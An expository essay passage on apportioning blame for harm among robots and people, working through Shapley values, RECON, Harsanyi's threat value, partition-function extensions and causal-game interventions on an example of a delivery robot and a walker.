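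The law often treats a victim's contribution to harm differently from a third party's. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers and certain other businesses liable for defective products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The business's liability to the victim stays the same if a third party's act also helped cause the damage, but a court may reduce or remove it if the victim's own fault contributed.

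If the robot's speed counts as a defect and a cyclist, rather than the walker, made the move that turned 2 units of harm into 10, the manufacturer would owe the injured walker compensation for all 10, though national law might let it recover some of the money from the cyclist. If the walker made the move herself, she could receive less, but only if she was at fault. She might not be at fault if she had seen the robot drive slowly on most mornings. The Shapley value assigns 5 of the 10 units to whoever made the move, whether or not that person was at fault.

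One way around this is to divide the loss only among the wrongdoers. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) uses weighted Shapley values to divide damage among several people who jointly caused it, according to causation and degree of misconduct. A companion legal paper, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, describes the task as apportioning a victim's loss among the people liable for it. This works well when the victim did nothing that affected the result. In the accident, the robot would be the only party left. If the calculation treats the walker's shortcut as a fixed part of the scene, the robot's speed accounts for 8 units, and the other 2 are assigned to nobody.

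### RECON and the people in the warehouse

RECON, an algorithm for teams of robots, also leaves out the people affected when it divides the penalty for side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) present it in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* for robots that do little or no harm alone but cause unwanted side effects together. Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for their combined plans, and if it is too high, a second component divides it among the robots. The robots then plan again, putting their tasks first and their shares of the penalty second.

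The split depends on how much each robot could have reduced the penalty by itself:

bᵢ = ½ × [R\* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

Bᵢ = R(s) × bᵢ / Σ bⱼ

Here R(s) is the penalty in the current situation s, and R\* is the largest possible penalty. The minimum is over the situations s′ that robot i could have produced by changing only the relevant features under its control, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Everything about the other robots stays the same. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The second line rescales the results so the shares Bᵢ add up to the penalty.

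Applied to the harm table, the formula assigns 5 units of harm each to the robot and the walker, since either could have reduced the harm from 10 to 2. But suppose the man reading on a nearby bench also counts as an agent. He could not have reduced the harm, yet his b is about 5, because every agent's b includes half of R\*. The other two each have a b of about 9. His share of the harm is therefore about 2.17 units, and theirs are about 3.91 each. RECON assigns less blame, but not zero, to agents who could not have done better. This matters less in training, where Rustagi and Saisubramanian also use blame to rank the robots and decide which of them should change their plans.

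The monitor already has the penalty function, either supplied by a designer or learned from human feedback. The robots don't have it in advance. RECON therefore starts with a number that is not available on the street.

In the paper's warehouse example, several robots carrying large shelves through the same narrow corridor inconvenience human workers who need to get through. The penalty for this depends on the size of the shelves and the number of robots. Each additional robot adds less to it, so an eleventh robot adds very little. The penalty does not depend on how many workers are waiting or how urgently they need to pass. It exists because of the workers, but the model gives these bystanders no policy, reward or share of blame.

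Their interests also rank below the tasks. If every optimal way to complete the tasks blocks a corridor, the corridor stays blocked. A delivery robot with the same priorities would drive fast to gain its 3 units, however much harm the walker faced, unless its designer allowed it to give up some performance.

RECON works well in its intended setting. Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested it on two small wheeled robots making deliveries indoors. The robots acted out an underwater task in which carrying chemical samples near coral could damage the coral. The layout made some side effects unavoidable. The table shows how often the robots were in a state that counted as a side effect.

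| Method | Side-effect states (%) |
|---|---|
| Naive: each robot considers only its task | 40.33 |
| Difference reward | 38.86 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83 |
| RECON | 10.33 |

The RECON version in this trial also used supervised learning to extend the penalties to situations outside the robots' original plans. The difference reward barely improved on the naive robots, and the gap was well within the variation between runs. The considerate reward, adapted from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, did worse than ignoring side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that with only two robots, each faced a smaller penalty and was less cautious.

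The fall from 40 to 10 per cent is strong evidence that dividing a penalty can help when the same designers control all the agents and decide what counts as harm. But the trial included nobody with goals of their own. The coral could not choose its actions, as a person who takes a shortcut can, and neither robot's owner profited from damaging it.

### Stipulating a measure of harm

A regulator could reply that somebody always has to choose the measure, and that there is nothing wrong with this. It could define harm as percentage points of injury risk and not count anyone's profit or convenience. Dehez and Ferey start in much the same way, defining a game in terms of potential damage before they divide anything. According to the encyclopedia, comparing people's resources or what they are able to do is also less morally problematic than comparing their satisfaction.

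This reply does solve the problem of units. If harm is the only measure, the values are 0, 2, 2 and 10 however anyone scales the walker's utility. Two investigators with the same facts and defaults would get the same scores, and the operator could not reduce its share by pointing to its profits. A public rule also lets people challenge the moral judgement, which is much better than hiding it in a training weight.

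But the regulator must also decide which losses count. The walker gives up 4 units by keeping to the path instead of taking the shortcut. If the official measure includes this inconvenience, taking the shortcut removes 4 units of loss as well as creating risk. Relative to the baseline, the robot alone then adds 2 units of loss, the walker alone removes 2, and together they add 6. The Shapley scores are 5 for the robot and 1 for the walker. Leaving out her inconvenience raises her share of the loss from one sixth to one half.

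An official measure also does not change what people want. The walker will still weigh the shortcut against her own risk, and the operator will still gain 3 from speed unless the score comes with a payment or a penalty. The measure does not settle whether a victim should bear any share of her own injury, or what each coalition is worth when the people outside it make their own choices.

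## What a coalition is worth when outsiders choose for themselves

A regulator can settle the units by counting only injury risk, but calculating the Shapley value still requires a number for "the robot without the walker", which nobody can observe because the walker was there. The calculation so far is based on the assumption that she would have been on the path, as a cautious person would. She might instead have done whatever suited her, and the harm would then depend on what she wanted and knew.

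Game theory and reinforcement learning define a coalition's value differently, as Garrido-Merchán points out. Game theorists take it to be what the members can guarantee if they make a binding agreement. Reinforcement learning researchers fix the actions of agents outside the coalition, usually at a default, and measure the result. Nobody can choose a walker's action the way a team's designer can choose an absent agent's.

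### One accident, several tables of values

In each row below, coalition members act as they did in the accident, so the robot drives fast and the walker takes the shortcut. The rows differ only in how the outsiders behave. The middle columns give the harm for each coalition.

| What outsiders do | Nobody | Robot | Walker | Both | Robot's score | Walker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe default | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
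| Pursue their own interest, knowing what the other does | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Pursue their own interest, but the walker expects a slow robot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Do as much damage as they can | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the coalition is empty, both participants choose for themselves and reach the equilibrium, in which the robot drives fast, the walker takes the path, and the harm is 2. Adding the robot changes nothing, because it would have driven fast anyway. Adding the walker puts her on the shortcut in front of the fast robot, which raises the harm to 10. These contributions are the same in either order of joining, so the robot scores 0 and the walker scores 8. The walker is assigned all the added harm because the baseline already includes the robot's speeding.

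These scores add up to 8, although the accident caused 10 units of harm. Shapley's formula assumes that the empty coalition is worth zero, and here it is worth 2. An investigator could enter a zero by hand, which would change the scores to 1 and 9. They would then add up to 10, but the walker would be assigned half of the 2 units of harm that the fast robot would have caused her even if she had been on the path. Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of Threats*, found a unique value for some games in which the empty coalition is not worth zero. Their result applies only when every coalition's value is the exact negative of the value of everyone else together, so it does not cover a table of harms like this one, with 2 for the empty coalition and 10 for both.

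Letting outsiders follow their interests also gives lower scores to agents who are expected to behave badly. Suppose a large fine had made speeding unprofitable, and the robot drove fast on this one morning because of a fault. Outside the coalition it would now drive slowly, so the four harms would be 2, 2, 2 and 10, and the scores would be 4 and 4. A normally careful operator would be charged 4 units for speeding that a habitual speeder would not be charged for. COMA's scores have the same defect, for a similar reason.

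If the walker wrongly expects a slow robot, she takes the shortcut whether or not she belongs to the coalition. Every entry is then 10, so neither participant adds anything and the row gives no basis for dividing the harm. Of the four rows, this is probably the closest to what would really have happened.

The safe default gives a more sensible answer, but it relies on a standard of conduct, namely someone's view that the robot should have driven slowly and the walker should have kept to the path. If the shortcut were a marked crossing, the natural default for the walker would be to use it. The harms would then be 2, 10, 2 and 10, and the scores would be 8 for the robot and 0 for the walker, the reverse of the scores in the second row.

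### Guarantees and threats

The worst-case reading is the oldest. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, defined a coalition's value as the largest total its members can guarantee themselves even if everyone else works together to keep that total low. This makes sense when one side's gain is the other side's loss, because outsiders who pursue their own interests will then also be working against the coalition. On a street, the definition assumes that the walker will get herself run over, since that is the worst thing she can do to a coalition containing only the robot.

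Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, trace doubts about this definition back to von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves, and to Shapley's 1953 paper. A threat may hurt the player who carries it out, and the table of guarantees leaves out that harm. In their example, if player 1 chooses up, the two players get either 1 and 5 or 2 and 4, depending on what player 2 does. If player 1 chooses down, both get nothing. Player 1 can guarantee 1, player 2 can guarantee 0, and together they can get 6, so the Shapley value is 3.5 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2. But player 1 can hold player 2 to zero only by playing down, which means giving up its own guaranteed 1.

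Kohlberg and Neyman prefer a value that John Harsanyi proposed in 1963, building on work by Nash. Harsanyi's value replaces a coalition's guarantee with its threat power, which is the largest margin by which the coalition can force its total payoff to exceed everybody else's. A player's value is the average threat power of the coalitions that include the player, averaged first within each coalition size and then across sizes. With two players, this is half the best joint total plus half of that player's threat power over the other. In the example, each player gets 3. If one of the outcomes of playing down gave player 1 one unit less, the guarantees would stay the same, but Harsanyi's value would fall to 2.5 for player 1 and rise to 3.5 for player 2.

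Kohlberg and Neyman prove that only this value satisfies their versions of Shapley's axioms together with one new axiom, balanced threats. The new axiom requires everyone's value to be zero in any game where no coalition can force a lead over the rest and the best total available is zero. This result gives the value a stronger justification than its predecessors, which depended on first converting the game into a table of coalition values, a step Kohlberg and Neyman call "arbitrary".

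The street example can be worked out from the walker's and the operator's payoffs in the original table, assuming that their units are comparable. If the robot drives fast, the operator gets 3 and the walker gets at best −2, so the operator is guaranteed a lead of at least 5. The best joint total is 2, which they reach when the robot drives slowly and the walker takes the shortcut. The operator's value is half the joint total plus half the lead, or 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, and the walker's is half the total minus half the lead, or 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. They get these values if the robot drives slowly, the walker takes the shortcut and gains 2, and she then pays the operator 3.5.

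The walker would be paying the operator not to endanger her. That may fairly predict how the two would bargain if the law let them, since each ends up half a unit better off than in the equilibrium. But it is a perverse way to divide an injury, because the more dangerous the operator can make the street, the more the walker owes the operator. Kohlberg and Neyman's value measures what a player's position is worth before play begins, and they do not offer it as a way to divide injuries.

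The deal also requires transferable payoffs and a binding agreement, both of which are rare on a street. An injury can't be transferred, and without a binding agreement, an operator that had already received 3.5 could gain another 3 by speeding up again.

In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026) extend the value to games that unfold over many steps. They assume that a coalition faces "perfectly hostile and coordinated" outsiders. One version of their value, HS-S, calculates each coalition's threat power over the whole future. The other, Coco-S, applies Harsanyi's calculation one step at a time, counting the players' values at the next step as part of their payoffs. Coco-S also gives a schedule of payments between the players, which sum to zero at every step.

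The two versions always agree when there are two players, but they can differ with three. In one example, player 1 can stay put, which gives everyone nothing, or move to a state where players 1 and 3 each gain one unit per period and player 2 loses two. Each period counts half as much as the one before. Player 2, like a bystander, has no say, and would lose 2 units in present terms if player 1 moved. HS-S gives player 2 a value of about −1.67 and Coco-S gives −1.75, so player 2 bears nearly the whole loss under both.

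On a small grid where three players had to cross one another's paths, the two players further from their goals paid the third to wait under both versions. The third player's value was 161.6 under HS-S and 185.9 under Coco-S. So even researchers who assume that outsiders are hostile, payoffs are transferable and agreements are binding must choose how far ahead the threats extend.

A less hostile assumption is that outsiders act in their own interest. In *The Subgame Perfect Core*, Chander and Wooders (2016) treat a coalition as a single player, let each outsider respond separately, and take the coalition's worth to be its payoff in the resulting equilibrium. Outsiders must act in their own interest at every later point in the game, so they cannot make threats they would not carry out.

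Under this approach, a coalition's value can change during the game. In Chander and Wooders's example, player 1 can stop at once, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, or let player 2 choose between payoffs of (4, 2) and (1, 3). Player 2 would choose (1, 3), which leaves player 1 with less than stopping would, so player 1 stops. Player 2 alone is therefore worth 1 at the start, but 3 if player 1 hands over the choice anyway. An investigator would likewise have to say whether the walker formed her "coalition" before or after the robot picked up speed. When a game has several equilibria, Chander and Wooders use the one that is best for the coalition, so the value is a single number only because they stipulate which equilibrium to use.

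### When the outsiders can form groups

With two participants, a non-empty coalition leaves at most one outsider. With three, it can leave two, who may act separately or together. R. M. Thrall and W. F. Lucas introduced the partition function in 1963 to handle this. A partition is a way of sorting everyone into groups, and a partition function gives each coalition a value for each way the others might be grouped. For three participants, it requires ten values, compared with seven in an ordinary table of non-empty coalitions. For ten participants, it requires 562,595, compared with 1,023.

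Suppose a van driver joins the robot and the walker at a junction. The robot alone causes 6 units of harm if the other two act separately, because each may dodge into the other's way, but only 2 if they coordinate, for instance if the driver stops and waves the walker across. The robot and either of the others cause 6, all three cause 12, and every other coalition causes none.

The walker's contribution now depends on where she goes when she leaves a coalition. The robot and the walker together cost 6. If she leaves and acts separately, the robot still costs 6, so she was adding nothing. If she leaves and coordinates with the van driver, the robot costs 2, so she was adding 4. Skibski (2011), in *Steady Marginality*, describes two opposite ways to settle this:

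- The externality-free value, from Pham Do and Norde, assumes that outsiders all act separately. Its defenders, de Clippel and Serrano, argue that a person who leaves is alone for at least a moment, and that anything that happens when she then joins another group is a side effect of that merger.
- McQuillin's value assumes that all the outsiders form one group. Skibski defends it by treating a move to an existing group as the basic step and the founding of a new group as something extra. He has in mind political parties and the oil industry, where new groups are rare.

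Both values turn the partition function into an ordinary table and then apply Shapley's formula. In the externality-free table, the entry for the robot alone is 6. The robot joins first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third, adding 6, 6 and 12 respectively. Its score is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and the walker and the van driver score 2 each. McQuillin's table is the same except that the entry for the robot alone is 2, which lowers the robot's score to 6⅔ and raises the other two scores to 2⅔ each.

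The walker and the van driver are therefore assigned more of the blame when they are assumed to be good at coordinating. This makes some sense, because people who could have reduced a danger by cooperating contribute more to it when they don't. But nobody has checked whether these two could have cooperated.

Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2018), in *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, give a picture that covers most of the other extensions too. Everyone starts at a meeting point and leaves in a random order. Each person who leaves either joins a group outside or stands alone, with some probability, and the score is the average amount by which each departure reduces the value of those still inside. In the junction case, only one probability matters. Let *q* be the chance that the walker and the van driver end up separate when the robot is the last one inside.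 The robot alone then costs 2 + 4*q* on average, and its score is

6⅔ + (4/3)*q*

Choosing an extension amounts to choosing *q*. Under the value proposed by Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, each newcomer is equally likely to stand alone or to join any one of the people already outside. With two outsiders, *q* is one half. With three, they all end up together a third of the time, all separate a sixth of the time, and as a pair and a single person half the time. Under Bolger's value, the newcomer is equally likely to join each existing group, whatever its size, which gives the same *q* with two outsiders. Hu and Yang give equal weight to every possible partition of all the participants, including the coalition's own members, and look at how the outsiders are grouped in each. That makes *q* three fifths.

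| Extension | Robot alone costs | Robot's score | Walker's score | Van driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Hu–Yang | 4.4 | 7.47 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Macho-Stadler | 4 | 7.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| McQuillin | 2 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Myerson | no single figure | 5.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Roger Myerson's value, the oldest in the table, does not average over the ways outsiders might group. The formula in Skibski (2019), *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities*, gives the robot 5⅓, which would require a *q* of −1, because it puts a negative weight on the harm the robot does alone when the others act separately. If that harm rose from 6 to 9, the robot's score would fall by 1. Whatever its merits for bargaining, a rule that lowers the robot's score when the robot becomes more dangerous is unsuitable for dividing responsibility for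 an injury.

### Can axioms choose one extension?

Shapley's four axioms allow only one rule for ordinary tables. Skibski and colleagues proved that the same axioms also allow only one rule for partition functions, provided that someone has first fixed the probabilities for where a departing person goes. Those probabilities determine what counts as a marginal contribution.

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces. In each piece, one coalition has a value under one grouping of the outsiders, and everything else is worth nothing. Additivity means the scores for the pieces can be added up. The null-player axiom relates the score in each piece to the score in a piece with a larger coalition, and efficiency and symmetry determine the scores in the piece whose coalition is the whole group. Earlier authors needed more complicated axioms to derive some of the same values.

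The null-player axiom cannot determine the probabilities, however, because they affect who counts as a non-contributor. If all three participants in the junction case together caused 6 units of harm instead of 12, the walker's share would depend on what participants do when they leave a coalition. If they stand alone, she never adds anything, so the axiom gives her zero. If they join whoever is outside, she adds 4 units when she joins the robot, and McQuillin's value assigns her two thirds of a unit.

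The best case for a single answer comes from work on Macho-Stadler's value. Under the ordinary Shapley value, every game has a one-number summary, its potential, and a player's score is the amount by which the potential falls when that player is removed. In *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*, Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024) extend the potential to games with externalities. They require it to equal the expected total value of all the groups in some random partition. They also require that the order in which players are removed makes no difference, that a game worth nothing stays worth nothing after a removal, and that null players get zero. Only Macho-Stadler's value meets all these conditions.

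In November 2025, the same researchers added a more intuitive argument for Macho-Stadler's value. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) proves that it is the only efficient value with balanced contributions. Contributions are balanced when removing one player changes a second player's score by as much as removing the second would change the first's. At the junction, removing the walker lowers the robot's score by 2⅓, from 7⅓ to 5, and removing the robot lowers the walker's score by the same amount, from 2⅓ to 0.

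They also characterise Macho-Stadler's value by consistency, which means that if one participant settles her score and leaves, and the rest divide what remains by the same rule, their scores stay the same. This is attractive when dividing a debt, because it would be odd if one party's early settlement changed what the others owed each other.

But removing the walker from the junction requires a rule about where she goes. Casajus and colleagues let her stand alone or join someone outside the coalition, with equal chances for each possibility, so the robot alone is assigned 4 once she is gone. If a removed person always stands alone instead, the externality-free value also satisfies balanced contributions at this junction. The robot's score falls from 8 to 6 without the walker, and the walker's falls from 2 to 0 without the robot. If a removed person always joins the other outsiders, McQuillin's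 value satisfies it, and each score falls by 2⅔. The removal rule therefore determines which value satisfies balanced contributions here.

Casajus and colleagues derive their removal rule from the conditions in their earlier paper. Their reasons for it concern mathematical coherence, and would matter to a regulator who needed a convention and had no better information. Macho-Stadler's value is a reasonable compromise at this junction, where it differs from both the externality-free value and McQuillin's by only two thirds of a unit out of 12.

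A camera could record how often drivers at a particular junction stop and wave people across. If they did so nine times in ten, *q* would be 0.1 and the robot's score would be 6.8. No axiom could have supplied that value of *q*, because axioms are not evidence about how walkers and van drivers behave. An investigator who had the value would have no reason to use one half instead.

More seriously, every extension takes the partition function as given. The axioms apply only after somebody has assigned the robot alone a value of 6 or 2, and so has decided whether outsiders behave cautiously, selfishly or maliciously. In the two-person accident, that decision moved the robot's score between 0 and 8. The choice of extension made no difference there, because a single outsider can't be grouped in different ways.

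Computation is a smaller obstacle. Researchers avoid listing all 562,595 values by describing a game with rules such as "if the robot is in the coalition and the other two are in separate groups, add 6". Skibski's 2019 paper studies two languages for writing such rules. In the simpler one, the time needed to compute McQuillin's value and the externality-free value grows manageably with the size of the description. The Hu–Yang, Macho-Stadler and Myerson values are #P-complete, which makes them as hard to compute as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. In the more compact language, only McQuillin's value stays easy to compute, because it needs only partitions into at most two groups. These correspond to ways of colouring a network with two colours, which are easy to count.

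These results concern the worst cases, and they depend on how the game is written down. Skibski notes that all five values are easy to compute for games written as partition decision trees. Sampling random orders and groupings also gives approximate scores. An accident with three participants is small enough to score directly, without either method.

### Why late joiners do not improve matters

SHAQ's guarantee that nobody would want to leave the group depends on convexity, which requires late joiners to add at least as much as early ones. A team can meet this condition, since a fifth robot may be most useful once the other four are in place. But road users act for themselves and compete for the same space, so a choice that may do little harm on an empty street can injure several people on a crowded one. If harm counts as a negative reward, late joiners therefore tend to reduce the total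 by more than early ones.

Once outsiders respond, even the weaker assumption that merging never hurts a coalition can fail. Casajus and colleagues use a standard model of four identical firms that choose how much to sell. On a suitable scale, each firm earns 0.04 when all four act separately. If two of them merge, the market has three sellers, each of which earns 0.0625. The merged pair earns less than the 0.08 its members earned separately, while each outsider earns more. This happens because the pair sells less to raise the price, and the outsiders respond by selling more.

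Whether a game is convex can also depend on how the outsiders group. The junction example, which counts harm as a positive number, shows this if the harm for all three participants together is 8 instead of 12. If outsiders act separately, the walker adds nothing to the robot alone and 2 to the robot and the van driver, and the table is convex. If outsiders coordinate, as when the van driver stops and waves, she adds 4 to the robot alone but only 2 to the larger coalition, so the table is not convex. A designer who wanted to rely on convexity would first have to know whether the outsiders would coordinate.

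## What changes when people adapt to the AI system

On most mornings no accident happens. The walker knows that the robot drives fast, so she keeps to the path and bears 2 units of harm. A difference reward compares fast driving with slow driving while keeping her on the path, so it counts the speed as adding 2 units of harm.

But she is on the path only because the robot is fast. If she knew it was slow, she would take the shortcut, and the harm would again be 2 units. So when she can respond, the robot's speed doesn't change the harm. It still affects her, because with a slow robot she would gain 4 units from the shortcut at a risk of 2, while with a fast one she has only the 2 units of harm.

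| What the walker does | Harm, slow robot | Harm, fast robot | Effect of speed on harm | Effect of speed on the walker's gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the path whatever the robot does | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Adapts to the robot | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

So speeding leaves her 4 units worse off, twice the loss in the frozen comparison, and a measure that counts only injuries includes none of that loss. The same adjustment gave the robot a score of zero when people outside a coalition pursued their own interest.

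Over 100 mornings, an inspector would expect about two injuries with either robot and might conclude that speed makes no difference. If the path were perfectly safe, the fast robot would have the better record, with no injuries, because nobody would dare to cross in front of it.

Real safety records count incidents in a similar way. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities. This is strong evidence that the cars crash less, but a crash rate cannot show whether people nearby changed their habits. Pedestrians may be keeping out of the cars' way, which is a burden the figure leaves out, or taking more chances around them, in which case the cars are even safer than the figure suggests.

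### When a more cautious robot leads to more injuries

Suppose the operator drives the robot fast on some share of mornings, chosen at random. The walker knows the share but cannot tell which mornings those are. As before, she takes the shortcut whenever the share is below one third.

| Share of fast mornings | Walker's choice | Average harm | Walker's gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | shortcut | 2 | 2 |
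| 30% | shortcut | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| 40% | path | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 100% | path | 2 | −2 |

If the operator cuts the share of mornings on which the robot drives fast from 40 to 30 per cent, harm rises from 0.8 to 4.4, because the walker now finds the shortcut worth the risk. She is still slightly better off than before. A comparison that holds her behaviour fixed predicts that harm will fall to 0.6. A regulator who wanted only to minimise injuries would have the robot drive fast on just over a third of mornings, which is enough to deter her from taking the shortcut.

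*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) found a large response of this kind in an experiment with 36 people. Participants in virtual-reality headsets delivered pizzas across a busy road for a small payment. They could wait for the traffic to clear or cross illegally through a gap in front of either a cautious automated car or a human-driven one. The estimated probability of crossing was about 73 per cent for the automated car and 26 per cent for the human-driven one.

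Participants could also signal to a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. When Şahin and colleagues compared only crossings with the same crash risk, the probability of crossing was 71 per cent for automated cars and 72 per cent for human-driven ones. This comparison left out trials in which people stepped out before the driver could respond, so the two sets of trials are not perfectly alike. Still, the result suggests that people were reacting to the lower risk and not to automation itself. The presence of a police officer also lowered the probability of crossing, by 20 percentage points in the main analysis.

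A payoff calculation in the same paper shows that even slight doubt can deter someone. A pedestrian loses 1 by waiting, gains 1 by crossing in front of a car that yields, and loses 1,000 in a crash. Crossing is the better choice only if the car will yield more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

This idea underlies a proposed remedy for what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, in which pedestrians learn that a vehicle always yields and keep stepping in front of it until it can hardly move. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a controller based on a model called Sequential Chicken, which divides the space in front of each party into squares. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle both choose whether to advance one square or two. The value of each position is the equilibrium value of the small game that leads to the next positions.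 Both become more likely to slow down as they approach each other, but the vehicle always keeps some chance of not yielding, so it relies on a threat, as does the robot that is fast on 40 per cent of mornings.

Soni and Fox's 27 participants each made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. The pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts. Their behaviour fitted the model best when avoiding a collision was worth only three seconds of their time, whereas Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. A safety operator on board could stop the vehicle instantly and did so three times. Each time, the pedestrian later admitted to deliberately testing the operator. They said they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

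Survey results are more mixed. In an Australian survey of 493 people, summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones. But in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), which analysed 153 responses, 0.65 per cent said they would cross immediately in front of a fully automated vehicle, and 41 per cent said they would wait for it to stop. When the vehicle had an external display for communicating with pedestrians, 8.5 per cent said they would cross immediately.

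Pedestrians also respond to how a vehicle drives. Earlier studies reviewed in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) found that most pedestrians stepped out without hesitation in front of a car that appeared to be driverless, but were more careful if it drove aggressively. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a virtual-reality study with 30 participants, found that driving style affected trust, and that trust was strongly correlated with how people crossed.

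Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires and simulations in which nobody could get hurt, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to real streets. But it gives good reason to doubt the assumption behind difference rewards and COMA that a pedestrian would do the same thing whatever the vehicle did.

### Changing the robot before or after people choose

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines the two kinds of comparison. A post-policy intervention changes something after everyone has settled on a policy, so the policies stay the same. A pre-policy intervention comes before they settle, so other people can re-plan. In the everyday case, switching to a slow robot post-policy reduces the harm from 2 to 0, while switching pre-policy leaves it at 2.

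Whether a change is post-policy depends on what people know about it, not when it happens. If the operator installs slower software on Monday and the walker has not heard about it by Friday, the change is still post-policy for her. A settled policy can also include reactions. If she could see the robot coming, her policy might be to take the shortcut only when the robot is slow, and then even a post-policy change in speed would change her route.

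Hammond and colleagues represent both kinds of intervention in a single model, which they call a mechanised causal game. For the street, it can be built in five steps:

1. Draw a graph with a variable for every choice, chance event and payoff, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The robot's speed and the walker's route both have arrows to the harm. No arrow runs from speed to route, because she chooses before she can see how fast the robot is going.
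2. Give each variable a mechanism that determines how it gets its value. For a choice, the mechanism is the agent's policy. For anything else, it is a table of probabilities or payoffs, such as the harm table.
3. Draw arrows between mechanisms to show what each agent needs to consider when choosing a policy. The robot's policy has an arrow to the walker's, because her best route depends on its likely speed. There is no arrow back, because the operator gains 3 from speed wherever she walks.
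4. Specify how the agents choose. A "rationality relation" lists the policies an agent might adopt, given the mechanisms it considers. These are usually best responses, but they can also be policies that are merely good enough.
5. Find every combination of policies that satisfies all these relations. If everyone chooses a best response, and each agent has one decision to make, these combinations are the Nash equilibria.

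A post-policy intervention sets the robot's speed directly, after the policies are in place. A pre-policy intervention replaces the robot's policy, which affects the walker's policy through the arrow connecting them. Difference rewards and COMA's score don't include that arrow, so they leave out this effect.

Some games have several equilibria, and the model then gives a set of answers. Suppose that when a fast robot meets the walker on the shortcut, an emergency stop ruins goods worth 4 units to the operator. The street now has three equilibria:

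- The robot is fast and the walker keeps to the path.
- The robot is slow and she takes the shortcut.
- The robot is fast a third of the time and she takes the shortcut three quarters of the time.

If the city closes the shortcut overnight without telling the operator, the harm will be 2, 0 or 0.67, depending on which equilibrium the operator and the walker were in. If the operator knows about the closure, it will always drive fast, since there is no longer anyone to stop for, and the harm will be 2. So the closure fully protects the walker only if they were in the second equilibrium and the operator does not find out about the closure.

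The main example in Hammond and colleagues is a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, while getting a job raises either worker's payoff by 5. A firm wants to hire only hard workers, but its automated hiring system's only information is whether the worker went to university. The worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium.

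Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows this, it can't infer anything about a worker from a degree, so it hires everyone and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. If it doesn't know, it keeps its old hiring policy, and the worker's expected payoff could be anywhere from 1.75 to 4.25.

An investigator with a set of answers can report the highest and lowest, check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, or assign a probability to each equilibrium. None of these establishes a single figure for blame, because that requires evidence about which equilibrium people were actually in.

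Attribution adds another difficulty because it concerns an event that has already happened. Hammond and colleagues first use the evidence to update what they believe about unseen factors and the policies in play. They then make the hypothetical change and work out the new result. For a pre-policy change, they must also decide which of the original policies to keep. They mostly recalculate them all, which is simpler but can discard useful evidence. If we know from records that a van driver always waves people across, and nothing about the robot influences his policy, we have no reason to discard that knowledge when we ask what would have happened with a slower robot. Their alternative keeps every policy that the change could not have affected.

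### Changes that only some people know about

In the accident, the operator knew the robot's speed and the walker did not, so the change was neither fully pre-policy nor fully post-policy. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases. They start with four basic interventions:

- fixing a variable, such as the robot's speed this morning;
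- fixing a mechanism, such as its speed policy;
- adding a variable, such as a warning light;
- removing a variable, such as taking the light away again.

They prove that each of these is a valid causal intervention and that every valid intervention is some combination of them.

A second theorem concerns which agents know about which changes. An ordered sequence of basic interventions can reproduce any distribution of that knowledge, with each agent choosing a policy at the point where the game matches that agent's beliefs. The sequence may include undoing an earlier change. To find the outcome, Mishra and colleagues calculate an equilibrium, fix the policies of the agents who will not see any later changes, apply the next changes and repeat. If there are several equilibria, their algorithm picks one at random, so a single run gives only one of the possible answers. The calculation is also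 intractable in general, though not for a game as small as this one.

In the accident, the robot is slow at first, and the walker settles on the shortcut, where the expected harm is 2. The robot then becomes fast without her knowledge, and the expected harm rises to 10. If she had known, she would have kept to the path, and the expected harm would have been 2. Telling her would therefore have prevented 8 units of harm, as much as slowing the robot down. A difference reward for speed shows only the benefit of slowing the robot down.

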